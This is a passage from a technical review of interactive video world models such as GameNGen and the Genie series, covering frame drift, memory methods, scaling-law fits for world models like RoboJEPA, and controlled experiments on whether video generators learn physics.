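This makes a vast amount of video usable, but a latent action stands for any hard-to-predict change, which in other footage might be a camera shake or a passing car. Eight codes are also too few to specify how hard a gripper should squeeze. To control a particular body, developers still need some recordings with real commands to match commands to codes. Bruce and colleagues needed only 200 labelled examples in one simple game, but a robot arm with seven joints would presumably need many more.

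### Why generated worlds drift

During training, a model usually predicts the next frame from real earlier frames. In use, it predicts from frames it generated itself, which contain small flaws it never saw in training. If these flaws made each frame half a per cent brighter than the last, the picture would be 3.3 times as bright after ten seconds at 24 fps. In GameNGen, before its developers corrected the problem, image quality degraded severely within 20 to 30 frames, even when the player stood still.

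They corrected it by adding random noise to the earlier frames during training and giving the network the noise level, so it learned to repair flawed input instead of copying the flaws. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) deals with the cause more directly. During training, the model generates whole clips from its own frames, and the training method compares the complete clip with real video. The model ran at 17 fps on one graphics card, but its training clips were about five seconds long, and quality still declined in much longer videos.

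Both methods keep the picture sharp, but they don't ensure that the world stays consistent. GameNGen stays playable for minutes, yet its network receives only the last 64 frames, or about three seconds. Ammunition and health persist longer because the numbers are on the screen. The network has to infer anything else from the recent frames. The view indicates which part of a level the player is in, and low ammunition suggests that the player has already fought the monsters there. When the inference is wrong, a dead monster can reappear.

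### Giving the model a memory

The simplest way to keep a world consistent for longer is to give the model a longer window of past frames. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reports that Genie 3 generates each frame using up to a minute of earlier detail. A user can turn away from a house and find it unchanged if they turn back within that minute.

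Retrieval lets a model use a long memory with less computation. *WorldMem* (Xiao, Lan and colleagues, 2025) saves past frames along with the time and the camera's position and direction. Before drawing a new frame in a Minecraft-like world, it finds the saved frames whose field of view overlaps most with the current one and gives the network only those. The saved times help the network account for gradual change, such as growing crops. But retrieval can't supply what no frame recorded. If a cart rolls downhill while the player looks elsewhere, the saved frame still shows it at the top.

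A simple overlap test can also retrieve a useless frame when two cameras point at the same spot from opposite sides of a wall. *VMem* (Li, Torr and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by estimating the scene's surfaces and recording which frames showed each patch. This kind of geometric memory works much better for buildings and landscapes than for crowds. The most extreme version of this approach is to export a fixed 3D scene, as Atlas can.

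Genie 4 adds a language model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, to keep track of events. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that Gemini divides the user's request into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie generates it, and revises the steps if the user asks for something else. An article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), gives the example of a kitchen fire, where smoke should appear, then the sprinklers start, then people react. A diffusion model working frame by frame can easily lose track of such a sequence.

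Text can record that a door is locked, but it is poor at fixing the door's shape. It also changes what the simulation is evidence of. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes a robotics experiment in which another Gemini model writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie receives the steps as captions while it renders the robot. If a caption describes the robot picking up a cup, the video will tend to show a successful pick-up, whether or not real motors could manage it. One of DeepMind's prompts asks for a robot arm that dispenses liquid into a lab plate and sets off tiny electric sparks. A model that follows descriptions is useful to a film-maker but a problem for a planner, which needs to find out what its action would cause.

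### The record from GameNGen to Genie 4

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2, which turns a single image into a 3D world with keyboard and mouse controls. It reached only 360p and let users do a few things for 10 to 20 seconds, according to PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google's Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025). Genie 3 followed in August 2025, and *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the current model on 27 October 2026. Unlike its predecessors, Genie 4 generates sound, including speech, along with the picture. The table separates how long people can play from how far back the model looks, because published figures often mix the two.

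| System | Date | Resolution | Frames per second | Length of play | Past frames used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameNGen | August 2024 | 320 × 240 | 20 | several minutes | about 3 seconds |
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | 360p | real time only when distilled | mostly 10–20 seconds, at most a minute | not listed |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | 720p | 24 | several minutes; one minute for subscribers | up to a minute |
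| Genie 4 | October 2026 | not listed | not listed | about a minute (DeepMind); two minutes (press) | not listed |

Genie 3 improves greatly on Genie 2 by every measure. Genie 4's progress is harder to judge. DeepMind emphasises its realism, sound and control by text, and lists "around a minute of continuous interaction" among its limitations.

Press reports of the launch were more generous, but they disagree about what lasts two minutes. Gangwar writes that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for that long, double Genie 3's limit, and gen-ai.news' *Google's Genie 4 world model adds audio, more realistic worlds* (2026) reports the same. But gen-ai.news' *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) gives two minutes as the maximum length of an experience, and an experience can last that long without the scene staying consistent.

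The comparison with Genie 3 suggests that Genie 4's two-minute figure is a time limit. According to the abstract of the NeurIPS talk *Genie 3*, that model stays consistent for minutes, so two minutes would hardly be double. But sessions lasted one minute in Project Genie, the prototype that *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced for subscribers in January, and 凤凰网 describes Genie 4's two minutes as twice that of the trial version of Genie 3.

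Most likely, two minutes is the longest a session can run with a coherent scene, and one minute is what DeepMind is willing to promise. DeepMind's description still said one minute when it announced the public release, which *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) dates to 18 November. So the figures don't establish that Genie 4 stays consistent for longer than Genie 3 did in August 2025. They also come without a definition of "consistent" or a count of the sessions that met it.

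How long GameNGen stays consistent depends on the definition. In a comparison published at the launch of Genie 3, DeepMind listed GameNGen's interaction horizon as "a few seconds". The GameNGen paper reports stable play over several minutes. Both are right, because the first figure describes the network's memory and the second describes how long the image stays stable.

### Other designs

Runway, which sells video-generation tools, released GWM-1 in December 2025. The model builds on Runway's Gen-4.5 video model and generates 720p video at 24 fps, the same as Genie 3. Runway offers separate versions for exploring worlds, for talking characters and for robotics, and the robotics version accepts robot commands as actions. A single model that handled all three would be better evidence of general knowledge about how the world behaves.

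The first version of PAN (2025), a series from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence that has reached its second version, uses separate models to predict the world and to draw it. A network built on a language model takes an action described in words and predicts a compressed state of the world, which a video diffusion model then draws. In principle, a planner could compare predicted states without drawing them, as a latent planner does, whereas Genie's users get only the picture. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 outputs actions as well as images and states.

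### The limits DeepMind lists

DeepMind lists six weaknesses in Genie 4, including its short duration and drift, which means that details and whole objects can change over time. Drift becomes more noticeable in longer sessions, after several complicated edits, or when the user moves around. Robots and game characters move around most of the time, so drift is worst in the uses simulators are built for.

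Simulating interactions among several independent agents also remains difficult. Other people's intentions are part of the hidden state, and the model has to keep track of them while those people are out of view. If two users share a world, the model also has to show both the same events from different positions. This weakness matters especially for the driving simulators that developers have begun to build on such models, because much of driving is anticipating what others will do.

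Genie 4 cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. Starling Lab (2026), a Stanford-based group that works on the authenticity of digital records, used Genie 3 to create a world from a 1930s photograph of migrant workers. When the user turned around, they saw dusty surroundings that suited the period but were entirely invented by the model. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Google's researchers discussed connecting Genie to Street View, the company's collection of street-level photographs. Photographs of the actual street would leave less to invent, but old ones could still be out of date, for example by showing a parked van that has since moved.

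Legible text often appears only if the user's description includes it, which would make things harder for an agent that has to read road signs. DeepMind also says the accuracy of live audio still needs work.

### What demonstrations leave out

The public knows Genie 4 mostly through recordings that DeepMind selected. They show real interactions, but DeepMind notes that it shortened the sequences. If a model ran without visible errors in one session out of ten, a developer who recorded fifty sessions could expect about five clean ones. Viewers who saw only those five couldn't distinguish the model from one that never fails.

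For the same reason, mistakes that remain in selected footage are informative. *Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026), a commentary on the launch, lists several that viewers noticed. A second castle appears as the camera moves during a dragon flight. A castle tower changes from square to round over about eleven seconds of footage, though cuts make it hard to tell how much playing time that covers. A motorcyclist gains a helmet, although the driver wears none in DeepMind's prompt. These are casual observations rather than measurements, but anyone can check them against the video, and they fit DeepMind's description of drift.

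Good images are even weaker evidence that a model responds accurately to actions. GameNGen simulates Doom, so it can be compared with the real game. People who saw short clips of the two side by side identified the real game 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% with 3.2-second clips, where guessing would give 50%. But when both received the same key presses, they often diverged after a few steps, because the simulated player moved at a slightly different speed and the differences in position added up. Each frame still looked like Doom. A planner that relied on the simulation to stop at the edge of an acid pool could misjudge the player's position and move it into the pool.

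A stained-glass landscape or a dragon race has no real version to compare with. Popular AI points out that DeepMind's launch examples don't include a repeatable physics test against measured trajectories. It proposes simple trials in which a tester puts an object behind a wall, walks away and comes back, or repeats one collision under changed conditions, and counts the failures over many runs.

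## Scaling measurements: how prediction and planning improve with compute and data

To predict how much better a larger model would be, researchers train the same design at many sizes and test every version on the same recordings. They give each model a real starting frame and the actions that followed, then compare its predictions with what happened. If the error falls along a smooth curve as they scale up training, they can extend the curve to estimate a larger model's error before training it.

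Zholus and colleagues, who built RoboJEPA, distinguish a scaling law from a trend. World Labs describes a trend when it says that Atlas improves with more training compute. A scaling law is a curve that also predicts how much the next tenfold increase in compute should improve results and when further increases will stop helping.

### Fitting a scaling law

Researchers measure training compute in FLOPs, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. In a transformer, each parameter takes part in roughly six operations per training token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about C = 6ND FLOPs. For 100 million parameters and 10 billion tokens, this is 6 × 10^18 FLOPs.

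The fit then has four steps:

1. Train models of several sizes and record each one's error at many points during training.
2. At each level of compute, keep only the lowest error that any size reached. These points form the frontier.
3. Fit a formula to the frontier. The usual one is the power law L(C) = E + A · C^α, where L is the error, E is a floor that the error approaches but never reaches, A sets the scale, and α is a negative number.
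4. Train larger models that played no part in the fit, and compare their errors with the formula's predictions.

Suppose the floor is 0.20, α is −0.15, and a model has an error of 0.30. Ten times as much compute multiplies the gap above the floor by 10^−0.15, or 0.71, so the error falls to 0.27. A hundred times as much brings it to 0.25.

Large models improve more slowly at first but keep improving after small ones level off, so the best model size grows with the compute budget. Researchers also fit power laws for the best model size, N ∝ C^a, and the best amount of data, D ∝ C^b, where C is compute. Since C = 6ND, a and b add up to about 1. If both are 0.5, a developer with 100 times as much compute should train a model 10 times as large on 10 times as much data.

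### Power laws in a video game

*Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024), from Microsoft, reported the first careful scaling-law fits for world models. The data was 8.6 years of recorded human play from Bleeding Edge, a fast four-on-four game. A separate tokenizer network turned each frame into either 256 or 540 tokens, and the player's controller inputs added 16 more. Transformers with 4 million to 206 million parameters then learned to predict the next token. Their loss is lower when they assign more probability to the token that actually comes next.

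The losses followed power laws, as they do in language models, but the best use of extra compute depended heavily on the set-up. Pearce and colleagues also used the same recordings to train policies, which predicted the player's next action instead of the next frame. The last two columns show what the power-law exponents imply for a hundredfold increase in compute.

| Model | Size exponent a | Data exponent b | Growth in model size | Growth in data |
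|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model, 256 tokens per frame | 0.49 | 0.51 | 9.5× | 10.5× |
| World model, 540 tokens per frame | 0.62 | 0.37 | 17× | 5.5× |
| Policy, 540 tokens per frame | 0.32 | 0.68 | 4.4× | 23× |
| Policy, one vector per frame | 0.66 | 0.34 | 21× | 4.8× |

The tokenizer matters because splitting a frame into more tokens makes each one easier to predict. That reduces both the model size and the number of examples needed, but by different factors. Pearce and colleagues checked the pattern on 14 days of recordings from a robot arm, with five tokenizers that used between 16 and 256 tokens per image. The size exponent rose with the number of tokens. It was also higher for text split into single letters (0.66) than for text split into word fragments (0.44).

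The best model size differs between policies and world models because they learn from different shares of the data. With 540 tokens per frame, a world model learns from 97% of the tokens in its input and a policy from only 3%. At 10^19 FLOPs, the best world model had 110 million parameters and the best policy 11 million. Replacing the 540 image tokens with a single vector per frame, computed by a small network, reversed the balance between model size and data. So a developer can't copy that balance from a language model, or even from another world model with a different tokenizer.

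The exponents are also less certain than two decimal places suggest. Pearce and colleagues mostly fitted the frontier directly, but also tried a method that assumes a particular shape for every training curve. For the 256-token world model, the two methods nearly agree (0.49 and 0.52). For the 540-token model, they give 0.62 and 0.78, so the recommended model sizes would differ by a factor of two after a hundredfold increase in compute.

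To test the fit, Pearce and colleagues trained a model with 894 million parameters, using ten times as much compute as any run in the fit. The predicted best model size and amount of data matched well at about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOPs. The loss was slightly off the prediction, which they attributed to training settings they hadn't tuned for a model that large. The result is good, but it comes from only one model and one map of one game.

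Models with lower loss also tended to generate better video. Pearce and colleagues had models at many stages of training generate 1,024 ten-second clips from real first frames and actions, then compared the clips with the recordings. Loss had a correlation of 0.77 with one standard measure of visual similarity and 0.83 with another. No planner used these models, and Pearce and colleagues leave open how well such scaling laws predict performance on tasks.

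### RoboJEPA: a scaling law for robots

RoboJEPA, which Meta released in October 2026, provides the missing planning trials. Zholus and colleagues combined 23 public datasets from 12 robot platforms, including single arms, two-armed robots and humanoids. The datasets contain 15,022 hours of video across all cameras and 6,692 hours of robot activity with recorded actions. One dataset, AgiBot World, supplies about 40% of the hours with actions. Each robot's commands pass through a separate small input layer, so one model can learn from all the robots.

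Zholus and colleagues trained eight predictors, ranging from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, with the same fixed encoder. Training compute ranged from 2 × 10^19 to 9.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. They measured error as the average absolute difference between predicted and real features over a nine-step rollout. They tested the models on unseen scenes from DROID, a dataset recorded with real Franka arms, and RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator.

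An ordinary power law fitted the results fairly well, but this formula predicted the larger models better:

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

The added term lets the exponent change with compute. Under an ordinary power law, the gap above the floor is a straight line on logarithmic axes. With the added term, the line curves downward, so each tenfold increase in compute removes a larger share of the remaining gap than the one before.

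For DROID, the published constants are E = 0.218, A = 7.96 × 10^−19, α = 1.91 and γ = 0.02308. At 10^22 FLOPs, ln C is 50.66, so the exponent is 1.91 − 0.02308 × 50.66 = 0.741. C^0.741 is about 2.0 × 10^16. Multiplying this by A gives a gap of 0.016, and adding E gives a total error of 0.234. The table repeats the calculation at other budgets and adds the ordinary power law that Zholus and colleagues fitted to the same data. The budgets in the last two rows are larger than that of any model they trained.

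| Training compute (FLOPs) | Error under the chosen formula (floor 0.218) | Error under the ordinary power law (floor 0.182) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10^21 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 10^22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 10^23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10^24 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 10^26 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Rounding the constants could shift the value at 10^20 by about 0.02 and the value at 10^23 by about 0.002. Under the chosen formula, the largest models are already close to the error floor. Increasing compute from 10^20 to 10^23 lowers the error by 0.065, while all further increases combined could lower it by at most another 0.005.

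### How far the extrapolation goes

Zholus and colleagues fitted four candidate formulas to models of up to 2 billion parameters, then tested the formulas on 33 saved versions of the two largest models, which have 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The formula they chose had an average error of 0.0006 on DROID and 0.0014 on RoboCasa, compared with 0.0020 and 0.0037 for the ordinary power law. All of these errors are small compared with the models' improvement over the whole range.

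The test is easier than it sounds for two reasons. First, Zholus and colleagues chose the formula because it did best on the large models, so those models can't independently check it. Second, one training step of the 8-billion-parameter model takes only 3.8 times as much compute as a step of the 2-billion-parameter model. If both trained for about as long, the test extrapolated to only about four times the compute used in the fit, compared with ten times for Pearce's team.

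The formula also has no theoretical basis. Below about 10^18 FLOPs, the DROID constants imply that more training makes the model worse. That doesn't matter within the range of Zholus and colleagues' data, but it is a reason not to trust the curve far outside it.

The floor is the least certain part of the fit because it depends on the curve's shape beyond the range anyone has measured. On RoboCasa it is 0.171 under the chosen formula and 0.075 under the ordinary power law. Zholus and colleagues favor the higher values, partly because another flexible formula gives nearly the same ones, and conclude that their models have learned almost all they can from the data.

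The training set-up makes that plausible. The 8-billion-parameter model trained for about 300,000 steps on 512 short clips each. At roughly three seconds per clip, it saw some 137,000 hours of video, or about 20 passes over the hours with actions. Pearce's team assumed that models can reuse data about four times with almost no loss of benefit. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the standard scaling formula comes from language models with plentiful data, whose developers didn't have to choose between buying new data and training longer on the old. Robot builders face that choice all the time. RoboJEPA's curves can't show which option is better, because every model in them was trained on the same mixture of data.

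### Which abilities appear at which budget

To measure how lower error affects planning, Zholus and colleagues built four tasks in simulated kitchens that the models hadn't trained on. The robot replanned after every action, and its score was the share of the starting distance that the gripper or the object had covered.

| Task | What the robot had to do | Steps per plan | Compute at which the ability appeared (FLOPs) |
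|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Move the gripper 25–35 cm through empty space | 1 | about 10^20 |
| Holding | Carry a banana, can or mug without dropping it | 1 | about 3 × 10^20 |
| Avoiding an obstacle | Reach around an appliance such as a coffee machine | 5 | about 10^21, levelling off near 10^22 |
| Pushing | Push a bag of flour 10–15 cm with a closed gripper | 5 | about 10^22 |

The order makes sense because the arm moves in every recording, so a model has many examples of how commands move it but far fewer of objects sliding under a push. Pushing is also harder to plan because the arm starts and ends in the same pose, so the starting and goal images differ only in where the bag is.

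The thresholds are rough. A push counted as a success if the bag moved towards its target at all, so the 10^22 figure marks only the first signs of the ability, not reliable placement of the bag. Pass-or-fail scoring can also make steady progress look sudden, because earlier improvements don't affect the score until the model is good enough to move the bag towards its target.

### Why longer plans needed different training

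Zholus and colleagues first found that more compute only weakly improved performance on the obstacle task, and that small models often beat larger ones. For example, a planner using the 300-million-parameter model scored higher than one using the 1-billion-parameter model. This happened even though the models were trained with the same recipe as those whose prediction error followed a clear scaling law.

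The likely cause was that the models had been trained to feed their own predictions back in for only two steps, while the planner needed five-step rollouts because the arm has to move away from the goal before it can get around the machine. Reaching and holding had scaled well because they used one-step planning, which doesn't expose this weakness.

Zholus and colleagues then changed only the end of training. For the last 5,000 training steps, the models trained on ten-step rollouts, with some of the images at higher resolution. For the 8-billion-parameter model, each of these training steps took 3.3 times as much compute as a normal one, but the whole phase added only about 5% to the compute used for the main training. After this change, scores on the obstacle task rose with compute. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters still scored no higher than about 0.3, with the gripper stuck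 on the wrong side of the machine, while larger models got the gripper around it.

Rollout length and resolution changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Longer rollouts are the more natural explanation, which is consistent with the finding in Self Forcing that training a video model on its own output reduced drift.

This episode weakens one of the main claims made by Zholus and colleagues, that prediction error is a reliable substitute for testing on a robot. For the final models, lower prediction error does go with better results on the robot. But the earlier models' error, measured over nine steps, also fell smoothly with compute, while their success at planning around an obstacle did not improve as steadily. A developer who had looked only at the error curve would have wrongly expected the 1-billion model to plan better than the 300-million one.

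### Success on a real robot

Zholus and colleagues also tested all eight model sizes on a real Franka arm. The planner searched over the gripper's position and opening but kept its orientation fixed. It scored 4,096 five-step plans in each of 10 to 15 rounds. Its settings were the same for every model, so differences between the rows below come from the models or from chance.

| Parameters | Grasp an object | Lift it and keep hold | Pick it up and place it |
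|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| 50 million | 30% | 8% | 13% |
| 100 million | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 24% | 10% |
| 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| 4 billion | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Larger models were clearly better at grasping and lifting. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while those with 2 billion parameters or more usually kept the gripper closed. Larger models also recovered more often after approaching an object badly.

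The evidence for picking and placing is much weaker. Zholus and colleagues report 30 trials per task and model, so the difference between 17% and 27% is three successes, which could easily be luck. The 2-billion-parameter model did best, and even the largest model failed about three times in four. (The lifting figures look more like 50 trials than 30, because no whole number of successes in 30 gives 2% or 8%.)

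For comparison, Zholus and colleagues ran π0.5, a policy that follows written instructions. It succeeded at 53% of the pick-and-place trials, about twice RoboJEPA's rate, but at none of the lifting trials. They suspect its DROID training data contained few instructions to "lift" something. The comparison is loose because RoboJEPA worked from a goal photograph and π0.5 from text. Still, scaling a world model to 8 billion parameters has not made planning the better method for pick-and-place, the most useful of the three tasks.

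### More video, better prediction, but no clear gain in planning

Robot recordings are scarce, so it would help if a world model could learn from ordinary video instead. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a large collection of YouTube videos. Like the first Genie, the model learns latent actions, but each one is a list of 128 numbers instead of one of eight codes. Training limits how much information the list can carry, either by adding noise or by pushing most of the numbers towards zero. A small network, trained on robot data, translates real commands into latent actions so that a planner can use the model.

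Garrido and colleagues varied model size, training length and the amount of video. Prediction on ordinary videos improved with all three. They also tested planning on recordings of a Franka arm, where the planner had to find three movements to bring the arm to a goal position. Longer training clearly improved planning. A larger model helped mainly in the version with added noise, and more video made no significant difference.

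The result is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that data is useless for planning. Moving an arm to a point is the easiest of RoboJEPA's abilities, and performance on it also stopped improving early. Extra video of people cooking or dancing may teach a model things this task doesn't require. Garrido and colleagues give a similar explanation.

The range of dataset sizes was also a less demanding test than it sounds, because a standard training run used only about 1% of the frames in the full collection. Results began to suffer only when the training set shrank to about that size. Above that size, a larger collection made the training frames more varied but did not increase the number the model saw. A harder task and a longer training run could give a different result.

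In a comparison of versions of the model on the robot data, the noisy version that planned best produced some of the worst rollouts. This can happen because a planner depends mainly on how the model ranks actions.

### Why errors from different models don't compare

A RoboJEPA error of 0.22 is a distance between lists of features, so it can't be converted into centimetres or failed grasps. Its size also depends on the encoder that produced the lists. An encoder that gave the same list for every image would reduce the error to zero, but the model would be useless. So a lower error from a model with a different encoder wouldn't show that it predicts the world better. Pearce's losses can't be compared across tokenizers either, because using more tokens per frame makes each token easier to predict. The 256-token version also lost details such as enemies' health bars, so even a model that predicted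 every token perfectly would have left them out.

Whether scaling works can depend on the choice of encoder. When Zholus and colleagues first used the V-JEPA 2 encoder, their predictors often collapsed above a certain size, and adding data often made training unstable. Neither problem occurred with the newer V-JEPA 2.1 encoder. The newer encoder is about as good at recognising actions and objects, and it scores lower on a test of intuitive physics (58.8% against 66.0%). But it is much better at tasks that need detail at every point of the image, and it has less than half the error in estimating depth. Zholus and colleagues suspect that a robot's world model needs this spatial detail most, though the encoders also differ in size and training. The model that Garrido's team tested uses a V-JEPA 2 encoder, which may be another reason it gained so little from scale.

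The floor is also specific to one training recipe. When Zholus and colleagues added longer rollouts at the end of training, the estimated floor fell without any new data. It would presumably change again with a different encoder or more varied recordings, so it is weak evidence of how predictable the physical world is.

Average loss can also hide errors on the parts of a scene that matter most for a task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that in language models, the relationship between average loss and task performance is far more complex than the loss curve itself, partly because the average conceals which tokens improved. In tests on 66 tasks, a network given the losses on individual tokens predicted accuracy 44% better than the usual formula based on the average. RoboJEPA divides each low-resolution camera image into 300 patches, and a mug might cover six of them. If a model's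 error on those six patches doubled while everything else stayed the same, its average error would rise only from 0.220 to 0.224, even though the mug may be the one object the robot has to move.

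## Controlled experiments: do larger models learn physics and the effects of actions?

A falling error curve shows that a model is getting better at predicting recordings like those it trained on, but not how it makes the predictions. Suppose a model trained on millions of clips of balls crossing a screen at speeds between 1 and 4. It could predict a new clip by applying a rule (a ball keeps its speed) or by copying the continuation of the most similar training clip. With so many clips to copy, both methods give almost the same answer for any speed between 1 and 4. For a ball moving at speed 6, the rule predicts that it will continue at 6, while copying predicts a speed of 4.

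Whether larger models learn physics and the effects of actions matters to a planner because it tries out many actions that nobody has recorded. Released video generators are hard to test because outsiders rarely know what data they were trained on. Text prompts raise the same problem as Genie 4's captions. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall only because the prompt described it falling. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the training data and compare the output with physics they know exactly.

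### Inside and outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024, presented at ICML 2025). They used a physics engine to make simple two-dimensional videos in which a ball moves at constant speed, two balls collide, or a thrown ball falls. For each type of scene, they trained diffusion models with between 22.5 million and 310 million parameters from scratch on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos. Each model received the first three frames of a clip, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest. A program then located the balls in the generated frames and compared their velocities with the true ones.

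Within the training range, scaling reduced the velocity error in constant-speed scenes from 0.022 for the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 for the largest. The measuring program had an error of 0.010, so little further measurable improvement was possible. For balls with sizes or speeds outside the range, the largest model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. More data didn't reliably reduce errors outside the range. A model with 89.5 million parameters had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 on the three dataset sizes, and a model with 456 million parameters did no better than the smaller ones.

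Gaps within the training range were less of a problem. When Kang and colleagues left a block of speed combinations out of the middle of the collision data, the models handled the missing combinations about as well as familiar ones. Wider gaps did cause errors. A model trained only on speeds of 1.0–1.25 and 3.75–4.0 tended to speed up or slow down a ball of medium speed until its speed was close to one of those ranges.

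Results for new combinations of familiar things fell in between. Kang and colleagues made each scene from four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, which gives 70 possible combinations. They kept 10 for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

| Model size (parameters) | Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
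|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should add variety, not just more video. The table doesn't quite prove this, because the number of combinations and the number of videos grew together. Variety is still the likelier cause of the improvement, since even 600,000 videos were enough for the familiar combinations.

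### Copying the nearest example

To test models outside their training range, Kang and colleagues trained one on videos of fast balls moving from left to right, then gave it slow balls, which it sped up. They trained another on the same videos plus their mirror images, so that half the balls moved from right to left. When given a slow ball moving right, this model sometimes made it turn around and move left. No law of motion would produce this reversal, but imitating a training clip could, since a slow ball moving right is not very different from a ball moving left.

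They also tested which features determine what counts as similar. They trained one model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 test clips the model kept the colour and changed the shape, so blue balls turned into squares. Tests of other pairs of features gave the order colour, size, velocity, shape, from most to least influential. A robot would need nearly the reverse order, because a cup's shape and speed affect where it goes and its colour doesn't.

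### What newer experiments change

These models were trained only on simple shapes, and the largest had less than a hundredth as many parameters as the largest Cosmos 3 model. Experiments from 2026 confirm that extrapolation is hard, but suggest that the copying explanation is too simple.

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports tests of single skills, such as drawing a shape with a given radius. Accuracy was 96.8% for untrained radii within the training range and 51.5% for radii outside it. The models could extrapolate about 4 pixels above the range and 2 below it. Even when they failed, the radius they drew was usually closer to the correct one than the nearest training radius was, so they weren't just copying radii from training.

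Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a partial rebuttal in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*. They fine-tuned each of six pretrained video generators, including a version of Cosmos 3, on 5,206 videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Each model has to generate the lamp's swing from the first frame and the movement of the ceiling. The training objective contains no physics term.

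Their most demanding test concerns a small effect. A pendulum takes slightly longer over a wide swing than over a narrow one. If T_n is its period for very small swings and θ₀ is the widest angle in radians,

T(θ₀) = T_n · (1 + θ₀²/16 + …).

A pendulum's period grows by 7.1% as its amplitude increases from 10° to 60°. The training videos contained little evidence of this, because only 1% of their two-second windows showed swings beyond 45°. But when given two seconds of a real swing, five of the six models reproduced the longer period.

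The tests also included pendulums outside the range of lengths used for fine-tuning, which was 0.81 to 1.51 metres. A model that only copied its training examples would make a 1.76-metre pendulum swing like a 1.51-metre one. In three of the models, the swing always implied a length outside the training range, in the right direction. For the best of them, Wan, the median error in the implied length was at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14–17% away from the true ones.

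One objection is that the generators had already trained on huge video collections, which presumably include swinging things of many lengths. In a control experiment that supports this objection, Li and colleagues trained two models on the lamp videos alone. These models had only about half of Wan's error on familiar cases, but they went past the training range in just 14 to 18 of 36 tests, roughly what Kang and colleagues' results would suggest for models trained from scratch. The rebuttal therefore shows that pretraining can widen the training range a lot, but not that a model can go beyond it.

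The lamp experiment also showed that a model can generate a bad video even if it has learned the underlying rule. Given a single frame of the lamp at 60°, where it started at rest, one model, Hunyuan, left it hanging there. When given two seconds of the lamp's real swing, ending in the same position, Hunyuan continued the motion correctly. The model had apparently failed to infer the lamp's starting velocity from the single frame.

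Contact was harder. In a version with a block that rocks and hits the floor, the predicted loss of rotation speed at each impact was only 31% of the true value. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that video models also do worse when several physical laws apply one after another, because the result of each event is the starting point for the next. These errors matter for robots because much of their work involves brief contacts with lasting consequences.

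*PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested whether three open video generators, without fine-tuning, produce the physical values requested of them, such as a given strength of gravity. It calculated the actual values from the motion in the videos. In one generator, CogVideoX, gravity depended on the random seed, which determines the starting noise, and not on the request. A planner that used a new seed for every plan would be comparing plans made under different gravities. Average scores can hide this failure, because averaging over seeds gives a reasonable-looking value that no single video follows. The test was somewhat unfair, since its plain synthetic scenes look nothing like ordinary training video.

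### 30,000 hours of people using their hands

In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of human actions. They trained Cosmos 3 models on first-person video of everyday manual work, such as folding clothes and rolling dough, which about 14,000 people recorded with head-mounted cameras. Given one frame, a text description and the upcoming movements of the camera, arms and fingers, a model generates the next 1.6 seconds of video. The 150 test clips came from a separate recording campaign with different people, places and equipment.

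A tracking program outlines the hands and the handled objects in both the generated and the real video. The score is the area where the two outlines overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. A square object in the right place scores 1. If it is shifted sideways by 11% of its width, it scores 0.80, and if shifted by 31%, it scores 0.53. Because of tracking errors, the highest measurable score is 0.93 for hands and 0.90 for objects.

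The study's main advance is scoring hands and objects separately. The model receives the hand motion as input, so the hand score mostly tests whether it can draw a given pose. The object score tests whether it can predict what the action does.

With the movements supplied as lists of numbers, the hand score rose by 0.12 between 300 and 3,000 hours of video and by 0.06 between 3,000 and 30,000, and a curve fitted to it levels off at 0.81. The object score of the 16-billion-parameter model rose by 0.14 over the whole range without slowing down, so its limit could not be estimated.

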